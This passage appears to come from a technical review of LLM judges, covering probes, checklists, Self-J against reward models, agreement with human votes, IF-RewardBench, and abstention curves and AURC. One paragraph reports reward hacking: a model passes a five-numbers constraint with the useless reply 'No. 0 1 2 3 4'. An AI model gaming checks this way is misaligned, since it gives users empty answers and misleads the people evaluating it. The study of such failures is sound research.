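| Model | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
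| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model with a probe beats the largest without one. The probe reaches 0.805 with the 1.7B model after training on only 100 questions. These results agree with Li and colleagues' earlier finding about probes, and here too some of the advantage must come from training on the labels.

Fine-tuning the whole 1.7B model raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.708 on the science questions. On a more uniform benchmark, with six criteria per question and some responses written to score high or low, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of these verdicts from 51.8% to 90.2%, slightly above the probe's 87.5%. Small models can therefore learn to write accurate verdicts, at least when the task has a fixed form.

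The probe is less reliable on unfamiliar material. F1 fell to 0.741 on responses from two other model families, and a probe trained on science reached 0.718 on medical questions. The probe also inherits GPT-4o's errors. Members of the research team agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's verdicts in a sample of 600, weighted by importance, but GPT-4o scored only 56.0% on the harder cases in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, not far above guessing. Two other models labeled those cases, so that figure is uncertain.

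### Where checklists fail

The checklist itself can be wrong. If the list for the rejection letter omits the word limit, the 94-word letter scores 1 instead of 2/3. An invented item penalises good responses. Such errors seem rare in IF-CRITIC, where manual inspection of 1,000 samples found 99.3% of items and 97.5% of whole checklists correct, but each error affects every response to that instruction. Equal weights are a problem even when the checklist is correct, because a letter that is one word too long loses as much as a letter that insults the applicant.

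Splitting an instruction into parts makes each judgment smaller, but soft constraints such as "warm" may still have no clear boundary between met and unmet. Pan and colleagues had three models check the same responses against whole lists of constraints without explaining their verdicts. GPT-4o's verdicts gave a score of 80% and GPT-5.1's gave 55%. Checking each constraint separately, with explanations, narrowed the gap from 25 points to 12. Requirements for keeping to an assigned persona and for general quality were among the hardest to judge. In Xie and colleagues' audit, people and GPT-4o also disagreed mostly about qualities such as completeness and clarity.

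A response can also meet every constraint and still be useless. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check. Three judge models gave this reply an average of 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint. Models trained only on such checks can learn to produce replies like this.

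Yoon and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response. The checks measure the first factor, which is the probability that the response meets the constraints. They don't measure the second, which is how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. Ren and colleagues' classifier doesn't measure it either, because its input is a response and a constraint, without the request.

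Constraint labels work best as a supplement to a judge of overall quality. Adding a constraint that the response must answer the request well would not replace that judge, because no program can check it, and a model that could check it reliably would already be a good general judge. The labels are especially useful for counting, which programs do much more reliably than language models.

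## Agreement with stronger evaluators, compared with reward models and other judges

The usual test for a judge of overall quality is its agreement with a more capable model. Ye and Ng had Self-J and six other methods score five models' answers to the 850 test instructions, and compared these scores with GPT-4's. None of the seven methods saw a reference answer.

### Self-J and six alternatives

Four of the alternatives involve no training on scored or ranked responses.

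- Perplexity measures how predictable a response is to the model that wrote it. It rises with the average of −log p over the response's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token.
- Sampling variance measures how much a model's answers to one instruction differ. The model writes three more responses, and an embedding model computes their average cosine similarity to the original. High similarity means low variance.
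- In self-rating, the model scores its own response from 1 to 10.
- GPT-3.5-turbo can also score the response from a prompt.

The other two are Auto-J and UltraRM. Auto-J is a judge trained on GPT-4's scores, and it writes a critique along with its own score. UltraRM is a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences between responses. Both were fine-tuned from Llama-2-13b, as were Self-J's judges. The table shows Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores, multiplied by 100.

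| Method | Ye and Ng's 13B | Vicuna 13B | WizardLM 13B | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Llama-2-Chat 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 1.23 | 15.19 | 12.75 | 12.13 | 15.99 | 11.46 |
| Perplexity | 13.22 | 13.46 | 6.47 | 29.25 | −3.99 | 11.68 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (prompted) | 15.21 | 25.98 | 19.07 | 20.05 | 22.78 | 20.62 |
| Sampling variance | 45.20 | 40.03 | 38.24 | 40.66 | 41.47 | 41.12 |
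| Auto-J | 37.02 | 39.68 | 37.88 | 53.71 | 49.43 | 43.54 |
| UltraRM | 43.50 | 44.18 | 50.68 | 63.83 | 62.69 | 52.98 |
| Self-J | 56.94 | 56.67 | 53.10 | 64.87 | 61.65 | 58.65 |

Self-J has the highest average correlation, although its scores account for only about a third of the variation in GPT-4's (0.5865² = 0.34). Most of its lead over UltraRM comes from Ye and Ng's own model (13.4 points) and Vicuna (12.5 points). It leads by 2.4 points on WizardLM and 1.0 on the smaller Llama-2-Chat, and trails by 1.0 on the larger one. With 850 responses, each correlation has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the two methods are about level on those three models.

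The comparison also favored Self-J. Each of its judges was trained on 30,000 responses from the model it would assess, to instructions from the same collection as the test. Auto-J and UltraRM are general-purpose and had no such training. Without self-distillation, Self-J's average was 54.56, only 1.6 points above UltraRM's.

Perplexity does badly because a model can write a false sentence in predictable words. Sampling variance works much better, probably because a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. Without any training, it beat Auto-J on three of the five models, though it needs three extra responses per instruction and cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time.

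When Ye and Ng added AlpacaEval's 805 instructions to the test, UltraRM (53.29), Auto-J (44.96) and sampling variance (40.19) did about as well as before, while perplexity fell to 0.08. A Self-J variant trained only on similarity scores fell from 47.40 to 41.76. When given a reference, Self-J fell from 70.34 to 65.42. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 3 points under the same conditions, so the change from its training instructions can explain only part of Self-J's loss.

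The judges also transfer to other models. In most combinations, a judge trained on one model's responses predicted GPT-4's scores for another model's responses better than sampling variance did. Vicuna's judge transferred best. A developer with a new model may therefore be able to reuse an old judge. But sampling variance is a fairly weak baseline, and UltraRM, which already works for any model, would have been a stronger one.

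### Three tasks for one judge

People use judges for three tasks, and a judge can be good at one and poor at another. An application that withholds weak answers compares scores across instructions, because it has only one response to each. Best-of-N sampling chooses among responses to the same instruction. A leaderboard ranks systems by their average scores over many instructions. The correlations in the table measure only how well a judge's scores compare responses across instructions.

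Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how far apart the first two can be. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores in the dataset, which many developers would accept. But when it had to pick the best of the four, it succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg also computed the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved:

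recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

Recovery was 21%. If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and the best choice is 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score does no better than a random choice, so its recovery is zero, even if it correctly identifies the prompt as easy.

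Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge that notices this will agree with the standard without telling the four responses apart. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation combines the two levels:

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r(between prompts) + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r(within prompts)

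The last term is 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06. So only 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from telling apart responses to the same prompt.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the numbers available on a scale from 0 to 100, and it gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Those pairs include 500 very easy ones, which raise both recovery figures. Self-J has fewer ties because its score is an average over ten probabilities. However, Ye and Ng had only one response per instruction from each model, so their correlations may also reflect a good deal of agreement about which instructions are hard.

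A reward model learns only from the gap between two responses to the same instruction, so UltraRM's training did not make its scores comparable across instructions. Self-J's training scores are ranks over all 30,000 instructions, which gives it an advantage on this test because the test compares scores across instructions. UltraRM might do better against Self-J at choosing among responses to one instruction, but Ye and Ng did not make that comparison.

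### Ranking 95 systems

Ye and Ng compared their own variants by how they rank whole systems. Each judge scored the AlpacaEval responses of 95 systems, and Ye and Ng compared its ranking of the systems by average score with GPT-4's ranking. GPT-4 ranks a system by how often it prefers the system's response to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Both columns are averages over the five judges, multiplied by 100.

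| Judge trained on | Pearson correlation across 850 instructions | Kendall's tau for 95 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | 47.40 | 46.57 |
| Self-ratings with the reference | 45.29 | 64.51 |
| Both, with self-distillation (Self-J) | 58.65 | 63.53 |

Similarity helps a judge score across instructions but doesn't help it rank systems. The one-point difference in tau is too small to matter, since Self-J's five judges range from 50.8 to 69.1. A likely reason is that similarity depends heavily on the kind of instruction, so it helps predict which instructions get high scores. But all 95 systems answer the same instructions, so what the judge has learned about them adds the same amount to every system's average and doesn't change their ranking. The same applies to choosing among responses to one instruction, and the judge trained on self-ratings alone also beat Self-J in best-of-32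 sampling.

A tau of 63.5 means that the judge and GPT-4 put about 82% of the pairs of systems in the same order. Many of those pairs are easy, because the systems' win rates range from 15% to 98%. The full results for Vicuna's judge, the best of the five with a tau of 69.1, show how it does on harder pairs. It can tell good systems from bad ones, but among GPT-4's top 20 systems it puts only 103 of the 190 pairs (54%) in the same order as GPT-4, which is hardly better than guessing.

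Some systems end up far from their place in GPT-4's ranking.

| System | Rank by Vicuna's judge | Rank by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0613 | 46 | 9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 72 | 35 |
| Claude 2 | 54 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo 0301 | 57 | 24 |
| Recycled-WizardLM-7B v2.0 | 8 | 43 |
| Recycled-WizardLM-7B v1.0 | 20 | 58 |

The judge ranked leading companies' models too low and small open models too high, which looks like a preference for one style of answer. Its training responses all came from Vicuna, an open model, so in training it never scored answers written in a style like Claude's. The judge's top 50 systems also all have average scores between 4.84 and 5.43 on a scale from 0 to 9, so a small preference for one style can move a system dozens of places.

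GPT-4's ranking also varies. AlpacaEval's first version, which compares systems against text-davinci-003, places GPT-4 0613 ahead of Claude 2. The second version, which compares them against GPT-4-turbo, places Claude 2 ahead, with a win rate of 17.2% to GPT-4 0613's 15.8%.

A consistent preference like this distorts a leaderboard more than random errors, which mostly cancel out in an average of 805 scores. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, argue that tests on individual responses overlook such problems because they ignore which system wrote each response. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) supports this. It used the same human judgments to test judges on individual responses and on whole systems, and the two tests ranked the judges quite differently. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), some judges' ranks also changed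 substantially between MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

### GPT-4 as the standard

In Ye and Ng's experiments, Self-J's judges learned to reward closeness to GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 then scored the test responses with one of its own answers in the prompt. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to long answers with numbered lists and writes its reference answers the same way, the judges will learn to reward those features, and their scores will correlate better with GPT-4's whether or not readers like numbered lists.

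*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this kind of circularity with web search. If we define the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, then BM25 gets a perfect score regardless of how well it serves people. The circularity is milder for Self-J because its judges never trained on GPT-4's scores, but GPT-4 still influenced both their training data and the standard used to evaluate them.

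A related problem is preference leakage, which *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines as a judge scoring a model higher than an equally capable judge from an unrelated family would, when the scored model was trained on data from a model related to the judge. The definition concerns models that write responses, but the same reasoning applies to a judge trained on GPT-4's references and tested against GPT-4's scores.

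The circularity casts more doubt on the 58.65 itself than on Self-J's lead, because Auto-J and UltraRM learned from GPT-4's judgments even more directly. Ye and Ng collected no human ratings to test against and relied on earlier findings that GPT-4 tends to agree with humans. Using a strong model as the reference remains common. For example, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b provides the "gold-standard" labels for training smaller judges. When a judge supplies the training reward, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends a final evaluation by a judge from another model family, by people on a held-out sample, or by a programmatic check.

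*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human annotators can struggle to assess long or complex responses, and that judges trained on their ratings inherit their biases. Even so, human ratings remain the best way to check whether a judge agrees with the evaluator it is compared against only because both have the same preferences.

### Current judges against human votes

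Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a test of this kind with five recent models as judges. Each judge compared the two responses in each of 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles on which a user had voted. It compared them in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. The battles involved nine systems, which make 36 pairs of systems to put in order.

| Judge | Agreement with individual votes (Cohen's kappa) | Kendall's tau for nine systems | Pairs of systems in the voters' order |
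|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 of 36 |

Agreement with individual votes was low for every judge, partly because Han and Kim left out battles that users had called ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Two judges still ranked the systems almost exactly as the voters did because much of their disagreement averaged out, but GPT-6 Luna's did not.

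The two judges closest to the voters were inexpensive models, and Haiku was closer than both larger models from the same company. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better stand-in for human preferences. Han and Kim stress that their test measures closeness to the voters' taste, not whether the verdicts are right, so a more capable model could still be a better judge of correctness.

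A developer without human labels might check one judge by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company, but this had limits. The voters had a statistically clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 pairs, and both reached the same wrong conclusion on the other. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7 of those. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of its errors but left a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs. When two judges agree, a developer can't tell whether the second has caught the first one's errors or shares them.

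The three inexpensive judges all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the battles where none of them called a tie. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or some users may have voted for a response most people would think worse. Both probably contribute, and we can't separate them with only one vote per battle. The results for pairs of systems give some support to the second explanation, because odd votes average out over many battles and all three judges were wrong about only one pair.

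### IF-RewardBench

Human annotators can give more reliable labels when the question is narrower. IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026, compares responses only on how well they follow their instructions. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models, and two annotators had to confirm every preference.

The benchmark counts one response as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Suppose A meets constraints 1, 2 and 3, B meets 1 and 2, and C meets 1 and 4. A is better than B, but A and C are not comparable, because each meets a constraint that the other doesn't. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, so they have a similar style and a judge can't succeed by preferring one model's way of writing.

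Judges do two tasks. In constraint assessment, they check each response against a list of constraints. In overall assessment, they judge responses without a checklist. General language models compare every pair of responses, and an Elo rating (a method from chess that turns wins and losses into a ranking) combines the results. Reward models that output a number score each response. The table shows Kendall's tau for ranking and F1 for detecting broken constraints for 8 of the 22 judges.

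| Judge | F1 on broken constraints | Tau with a checklist | Tau without a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B reward model) | – | – | 0.133 |
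| RRM-32B (judge trained as a reward model) | – | – | 0.072 |

The judges' main weakness is that they mark too many constraints as satisfied. Llama-3.3-70B has an F1 of 0.845 on satisfied constraints, but a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85, because 74.6% of constraints are satisfied. That judge's F1 on broken constraints would be zero. Llama's is 0.335, so it notices some violations, but not nearly enough to rank responses that differ by one or two constraints. Judges did best on numbers and formats and worst on style and the situation the response is supposed to fit, where the gap between models and people was also widest.

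Judging is harder without the checklist because the judge must find the constraints itself. The difference is largest when some constraints are in a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and takes priority over the user's instructions. In those cases, DeepSeek-V3.2's tau fell from 0.415 with a checklist to 0.208 without one, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.296 to −0.062, slightly worse than ranking at random.

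Every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2, and Wen and colleagues conclude that such models generalise poorly. That conclusion is fair when the comparison is with Gemini and GPT-5-mini, but differences in size and quality explain much of the gap. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, matched Qwen-3-32B and beat Llama-3.3-70B, even though it only scored each response individually while those models compared every pair. The clearer divide is therefore between the strongest general models and all the other models.

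Reasoning at length improves agreement. When Wen and colleagues turned off GLM-4.6's reasoning, its tau with a checklist dropped from 0.422 to 0.284. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised tau to 0.484, and using more than seven brought no further gain.

IF-RewardBench seems to predict how useful a judge is in practice better than earlier benchmarks do. Wen and colleagues had 15 judges choose the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, and people then checked the choices. The judges' rankings on IF-RewardBench matched their success at this task more closely than their rankings on earlier benchmarks did.

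Neither Self-J nor Self-Taught Evaluators is among the 22 judges, so it is unknown how well judges trained without human labels would do. Self-Taught Evaluators' score of 88.3 on RewardBench is a poor predictor, because other judges with strong results on older benchmarks did badly here. The results also predate the newest models, which have probably narrowed the gap with human annotators.

### Model size and training data

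IF-RewardBench suggests that larger judges are better, but the models it compares differ in many ways besides size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied size within one family, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge short stories. They measured these judges against Gold, a 32B model they had trained on Reddit votes on stories. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not trained on. They trained the smaller judges on Gold's verdicts on about 22,000 pairs of stories, so human votes influenced these judges only through Gold.

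A 4B judge that reasons before it answers agreed with Gold 60.0% of the time before training and 83.2% after J1-style reinforcement learning on Gold's verdicts. Training it to imitate a 32B model's written reasoning achieved only 64.7%. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with Gold more often than judges that gave only a verdict.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train story-writing models. The writing model produced two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the model more likely to write stories like the one picked. Gold compared the resulting stories, and its choices determined each writing model's Elo rating. The table shows the average of a 4B writing model's five best ratings during training.

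| Judge size | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

Judges larger than the writing model still brought gains. Across all the combinations of sizes, a fitted line gives a gain of 136 points for each doubling of a verdict-only judge's size, equivalent to winning about 69% of comparisons. Between 4B and 14B, the gain was smaller, about 90 points per doubling. Doubling the writing model's size added more, 176 points. These figures come from 16 combinations with one training run each, so they are less reliable for predicting the gain from further doubling.

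Reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than verdict-only judges on the original stories, but verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated writing model in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better writing model after 250 steps of its own training, when it agreed with Gold 79.2% of the time, than after 300 steps, when it agreed 82.3% of the time. Agreement on human-written stories may not carry over to the stories a model writes during training. Gold also gives only verdicts, so its preferences may be closer to those of verdict-only judges. A different Qwen3 model preferred the stories from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to decide between these explanations.

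Neither study shows how much data a judge needs. Raychev and colleagues varied the number of training steps but not the number of labelled pairs, and Ye and Ng trained every judge on 30,000 examples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but for reward models of up to 4B parameters that output only a number.

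## Discarding low-scored responses: quality at different abstention rates

Ye and Ng built Self-J for what they call selective instruction following, in which a system shows a response only if the judge scores it highly enough. For example, someone who asks about a drug dose may be better off with no answer than with a fluent wrong one. To tell how well this works, we need to know how good the remaining responses are when the system withholds a tenth, half, or nearly all of them. The correlations in the previous section don't directly show this.

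### The threshold rule

The model writes a response y′ to the instruction x, and the judge gives it a score z without using a reference answer. The developer chooses a threshold η, and the system shows the response if z ≥ η and discards it otherwise.

Suppose a test set has n responses. Response i has the judge score zᵢ and the evaluator score sᵢ, and k(η) is the number of responses with zᵢ ≥ η. Then

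coverage = k(η) / n

abstention rate = 1 − k(η) / n

mean quality = (1 / k(η)) Σ sᵢ, summed over the responses with zᵢ ≥ η

Raising η never increases coverage. It should raise mean quality, but only if the judge gives low scores to responses that the evaluator also rates poorly.

Because the threshold is outside the model, the developer can change it at any time. Telling a model to apply a threshold itself works much less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with prompts that stated how sure they should be before answering. With a stated threshold of 0.75, a prompt format that offered abstention as a reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so abstention depended on the prompt's wording rather than the number. Models trained to abstain are also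 hard to adjust. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrained one such model with different rewards for abstaining, and its coverage barely changed.

With a judge, the model has to write the whole response before the system can discard it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models to decide in advance whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. Its results also show that a model can abstain at about the right rate but on the wrong problems. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Random choices at the same rate would have been right about 71% of the time.

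### From a threshold to a curve

Suppose ten responses, ranked from highest to lowest judge score, have evaluator scores of 9, 8, 6, 8, 7, 5, 6, 3, 4 and 2. Raising η removes them one at a time from the end of the list.

| Abstention rate | Responses kept | Mean quality | Mean with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 20% | 8 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.60 | 7.60 |
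| 60% | 4 | 7.75 | 8.00 |
| 70% | 3 | 7.67 | 8.33 |

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, call the plot of the mean against the abstention rate the Quality vs Abstention curve. If the judge scored at random, the curve would stay near 5.8 at every rate, apart from chance variation, so its height above 5.8 measures the judge's contribution.

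At 50% abstention, this judge does as well as a perfect one. It keeps the right five responses, and although it ranks some of them in the wrong order, the order within the kept group doesn't affect the mean. At 70%, it keeps a response that deserves a 6 and discards one that deserves an 8, so the mean falls slightly even though the system is discarding more responses.

Removing a response with score s from k responses with mean m changes the mean by (m − s) / (k − 1). The same mistake therefore moves the curve more when few responses remain, so the curve is noisier at high abstention rates.

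Two methods should be compared at the same abstention rate. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers only 5% of the questions with 99% accuracy, and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first model makes fewer errors per answer, but the second might match it if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. *I-CALM* (2026) also notes that a lower error rate among the answers shown may only mean that the model refuses more often.

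### Self-J's curves

Ye and Ng drew these curves for the responses to their 850 test instructions, using GPT-4's score to measure quality. For a given model, the curves for all the judges start at the same point, because no responses are discarded at 0% abstention. That point is 6.17 for the model Ye and Ng tuned themselves and 6.69 for WizardLM. Ye and Ng published the rest of the curves only as plots without values, so readers can see the direction of the differences between judges but not their exact size.

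Self-J consistently kept responses with higher GPT-4 scores than the other methods did across abstention rates. It also beat its two simpler variants, one trained only on similarity to the reference and the other only on self-ratings. Sampling variance, which needs no training, performed about as well as both variants and the reward model UltraRM. Auto-J, the judge distilled from GPT-4's scores, did poorly at high abstention rates.

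Sampling variance is therefore a reasonable way for a developer without a judge to withhold weak answers. Over many users, however, generating the extra responses it requires could cost more than training a judge once.

### What one correlation can hide

These results differ from what the correlations suggest. UltraRM's average correlation with GPT-4 was almost 12 points higher than sampling variance's, yet their curves were close. Auto-J's correlation was slightly higher than sampling variance's, but Auto-J was weak at high abstention rates.

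Two judges with the same correlation can keep responses of different quality, because a correlation uses all the responses while a point on the curve depends only on which ones are above the threshold. Suppose ten responses deserve the scores 10 down to 1. Judge A ranks them correctly except that it reverses the top three, and Judge B ranks them correctly except that it reverses the bottom three. Both put 42 of the 45 pairs in the right order, so both have a Kendall's tau of 0.87. If each assigns the scores 10 to 1 in its own order, both also have a Pearson correlation of 0.95. But at 80% abstention, the responses A keeps have a mean deserved score of 8.5, compared with 9.5 for B. At 10% abstention, A's mean is higher, 6.0 compared with 5.8, because A discards the worst response and B discards the third worst.

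Ren and colleagues found that which of two methods better chose the machine translations to withhold depended on how many were withheld. They trained a model to translate English news into French, then tested it on news and on unfamiliar material such as film subtitles and Reddit comments. One method ranked translations by perplexity, and the other by how much the input differed from the training data. Perplexity agreed better with translation quality overall (a tau of 0.286 against 0.195) and kept better translations when the system withheld less than 65% of them. Above 65%, the measure of unfamiliarity did better. Adding the two rankings together beat either one alone at almost every rate, much as mixing self-ratings with similarity helped Self-J.

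Ties may explain Auto-J's weakness, although Ye and Ng don't discuss the cause. If a judge gives its top rating to 200 of 850 responses, no threshold can separate the best 85 of them. The system must keep all 200 or break the tie at random. Self-J's expected scores are decimals, so they rarely tie.

### Comparing answers to different questions

The same threshold applies to every instruction, so the judge's scores have to be comparable even between a recipe and a computer program. Suppose a judge adds 2 points to every response about cooking. This wouldn't change which of 32 recipes for the same dish it chooses in best-of-N sampling, but with a threshold the system would show poor recipes and withhold better programs.

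In Ye and Ng's experiments, the judge trained only on self-ratings beat Self-J in best-of-32 sampling, but Self-J did better on the abstention curves. This is probably because similarity to the reference mainly helps a judge tell which instructions get good answers, as the ranking of 95 systems also suggested.

A judge can therefore produce a good curve largely by recognising hard instructions. A tester could check whether it also spots flaws in particular responses by collecting several responses to each instruction and seeing whether the judge discards the worse ones.

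### Quality is not agreement

The curve measures the quality of the kept responses, not how often the judge and the evaluator agree about them. In the worked example, the judge and the evaluator agree fairly well on the order of all ten responses, with a tau of 0.78 if the two tied pairs count as neither right nor wrong. At 50% abstention, mean quality rises from 5.8 to 7.6, but tau among the five kept responses falls to 0.50, because discarding the other five removes the easy comparisons between good and bad responses and leaves only close ones.

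The two goals also call for withholding different cases. Selective instruction following discards a response when the judge puts nearly all its probability on a score of 1, even though that verdict is reliable. If the judge splits its probability evenly between 5 and 9, the expected score of 7 may be high enough to show the response, although the verdict is doubtful. A system designed to give only reliable verdicts would keep the first verdict and withhold the second, which requires a measure of the judge's certainty as well as its score.

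### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Selective prediction is the current name for letting a system decline to decide doubtful cases, and the usual early reference is Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. Ye and Ng took their formulation from *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), where a system answers a question only if its confidence reaches a threshold. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to free text, using a model's assessment of its own answers instead of their probability.

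In selective prediction, the usual measure is risk, the share of kept answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). This curve reverses both axes of the quality curve, so lower is better and withholding more answers means moving left.

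Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarised the curve by its area, known as AURC. If rₖ is the risk among the k responses with the highest scores, then

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ rₖ, for k = 1, 2, …, n

Using this with a judge requires deciding which responses count as errors. If a response in the worked example is an error when the evaluator gives it less than 6, four of the ten are errors. The risk is 0 for the first five values of k, and then 0.17, 0.14, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40, so the AURC is 0.129. Random ordering would give 0.40 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 0.113.

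Even a perfect ordering has an AURC above zero, because at high coverage the system has to keep some bad responses. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the perfect ordering's AURC to get the excess AURC, which is about 0.017 here. This makes comparisons between models fairer, since a model that writes better responses has a lower AURC even if its judge is no better at ordering them.

Mistakes at the top of the ranking add the most to the area under the risk-coverage curve. The response ranked j-th is in every kept set of size j or larger, so its weight in the area is (1/n)(1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n). With ten responses, the weight is 0.29 for the first and 0.01 for the last. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) likewise shows that the area is equivalent to a reweighted average of the individual errors.

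Averaging the quality curve does not require defining a bad response. In the worked example, the average over all ten kept sets is 7.32, compared with 7.44 for a perfect ordering and 5.8 for a random one, so the judge achieves about 93% of the possible gain over a random ordering.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) can also hide an increase in risk at the low abstention rates a developer might choose. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and concluded that abstention sharply reduces risk. The AURCs support this conclusion. FLAN-T5, the most accurate model, had an AURC of 0.389, compared with a risk of 0.44 when it answered everything. But withholding the least confident 10% of its answers raised the risk to 0.451, and withholding 20% raised it to 0.463. All six models had a higher risk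 at 90% and 80% coverage than at full coverage, so abstention reduced risk only when they withheld more answers.

### Choosing the threshold

The curve depends only on the order of the judge's scores, as Kamath and colleagues point out for selective prediction in general, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. The right value of η, however, depends on the scale of the scores. A Self-J score is roughly a rank among one model's responses, so η = 5 does not correspond to a fixed level of quality.

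A developer can set the abstention rate without labels. To withhold 20% of responses, they can score a batch of typical responses and set η so that 20% fall below it. To reach a target quality instead, they need evaluator scores for some of those responses, because only those scores measure how good the kept responses are.

The best abstention rate depends on how much harm a bad answer does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer to a factual question, deducts τ points for a wrong one, and gives zero for an abstention. Showing an answer that has probability p of being correct therefore scores p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ points on average, so the system should answer only when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85, one wrong answer cancels out nearly six correct ones.

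### Small samples, hard topics and new data

At 90% abstention, only 85 of Ye and Ng's 850 responses remain. Assuming the GPT-4 scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for the mean score would be about ±0.4 points, compared with ±0.13 for all 850. Small gaps between judges at the right-hand end of the curves may therefore be due to chance.

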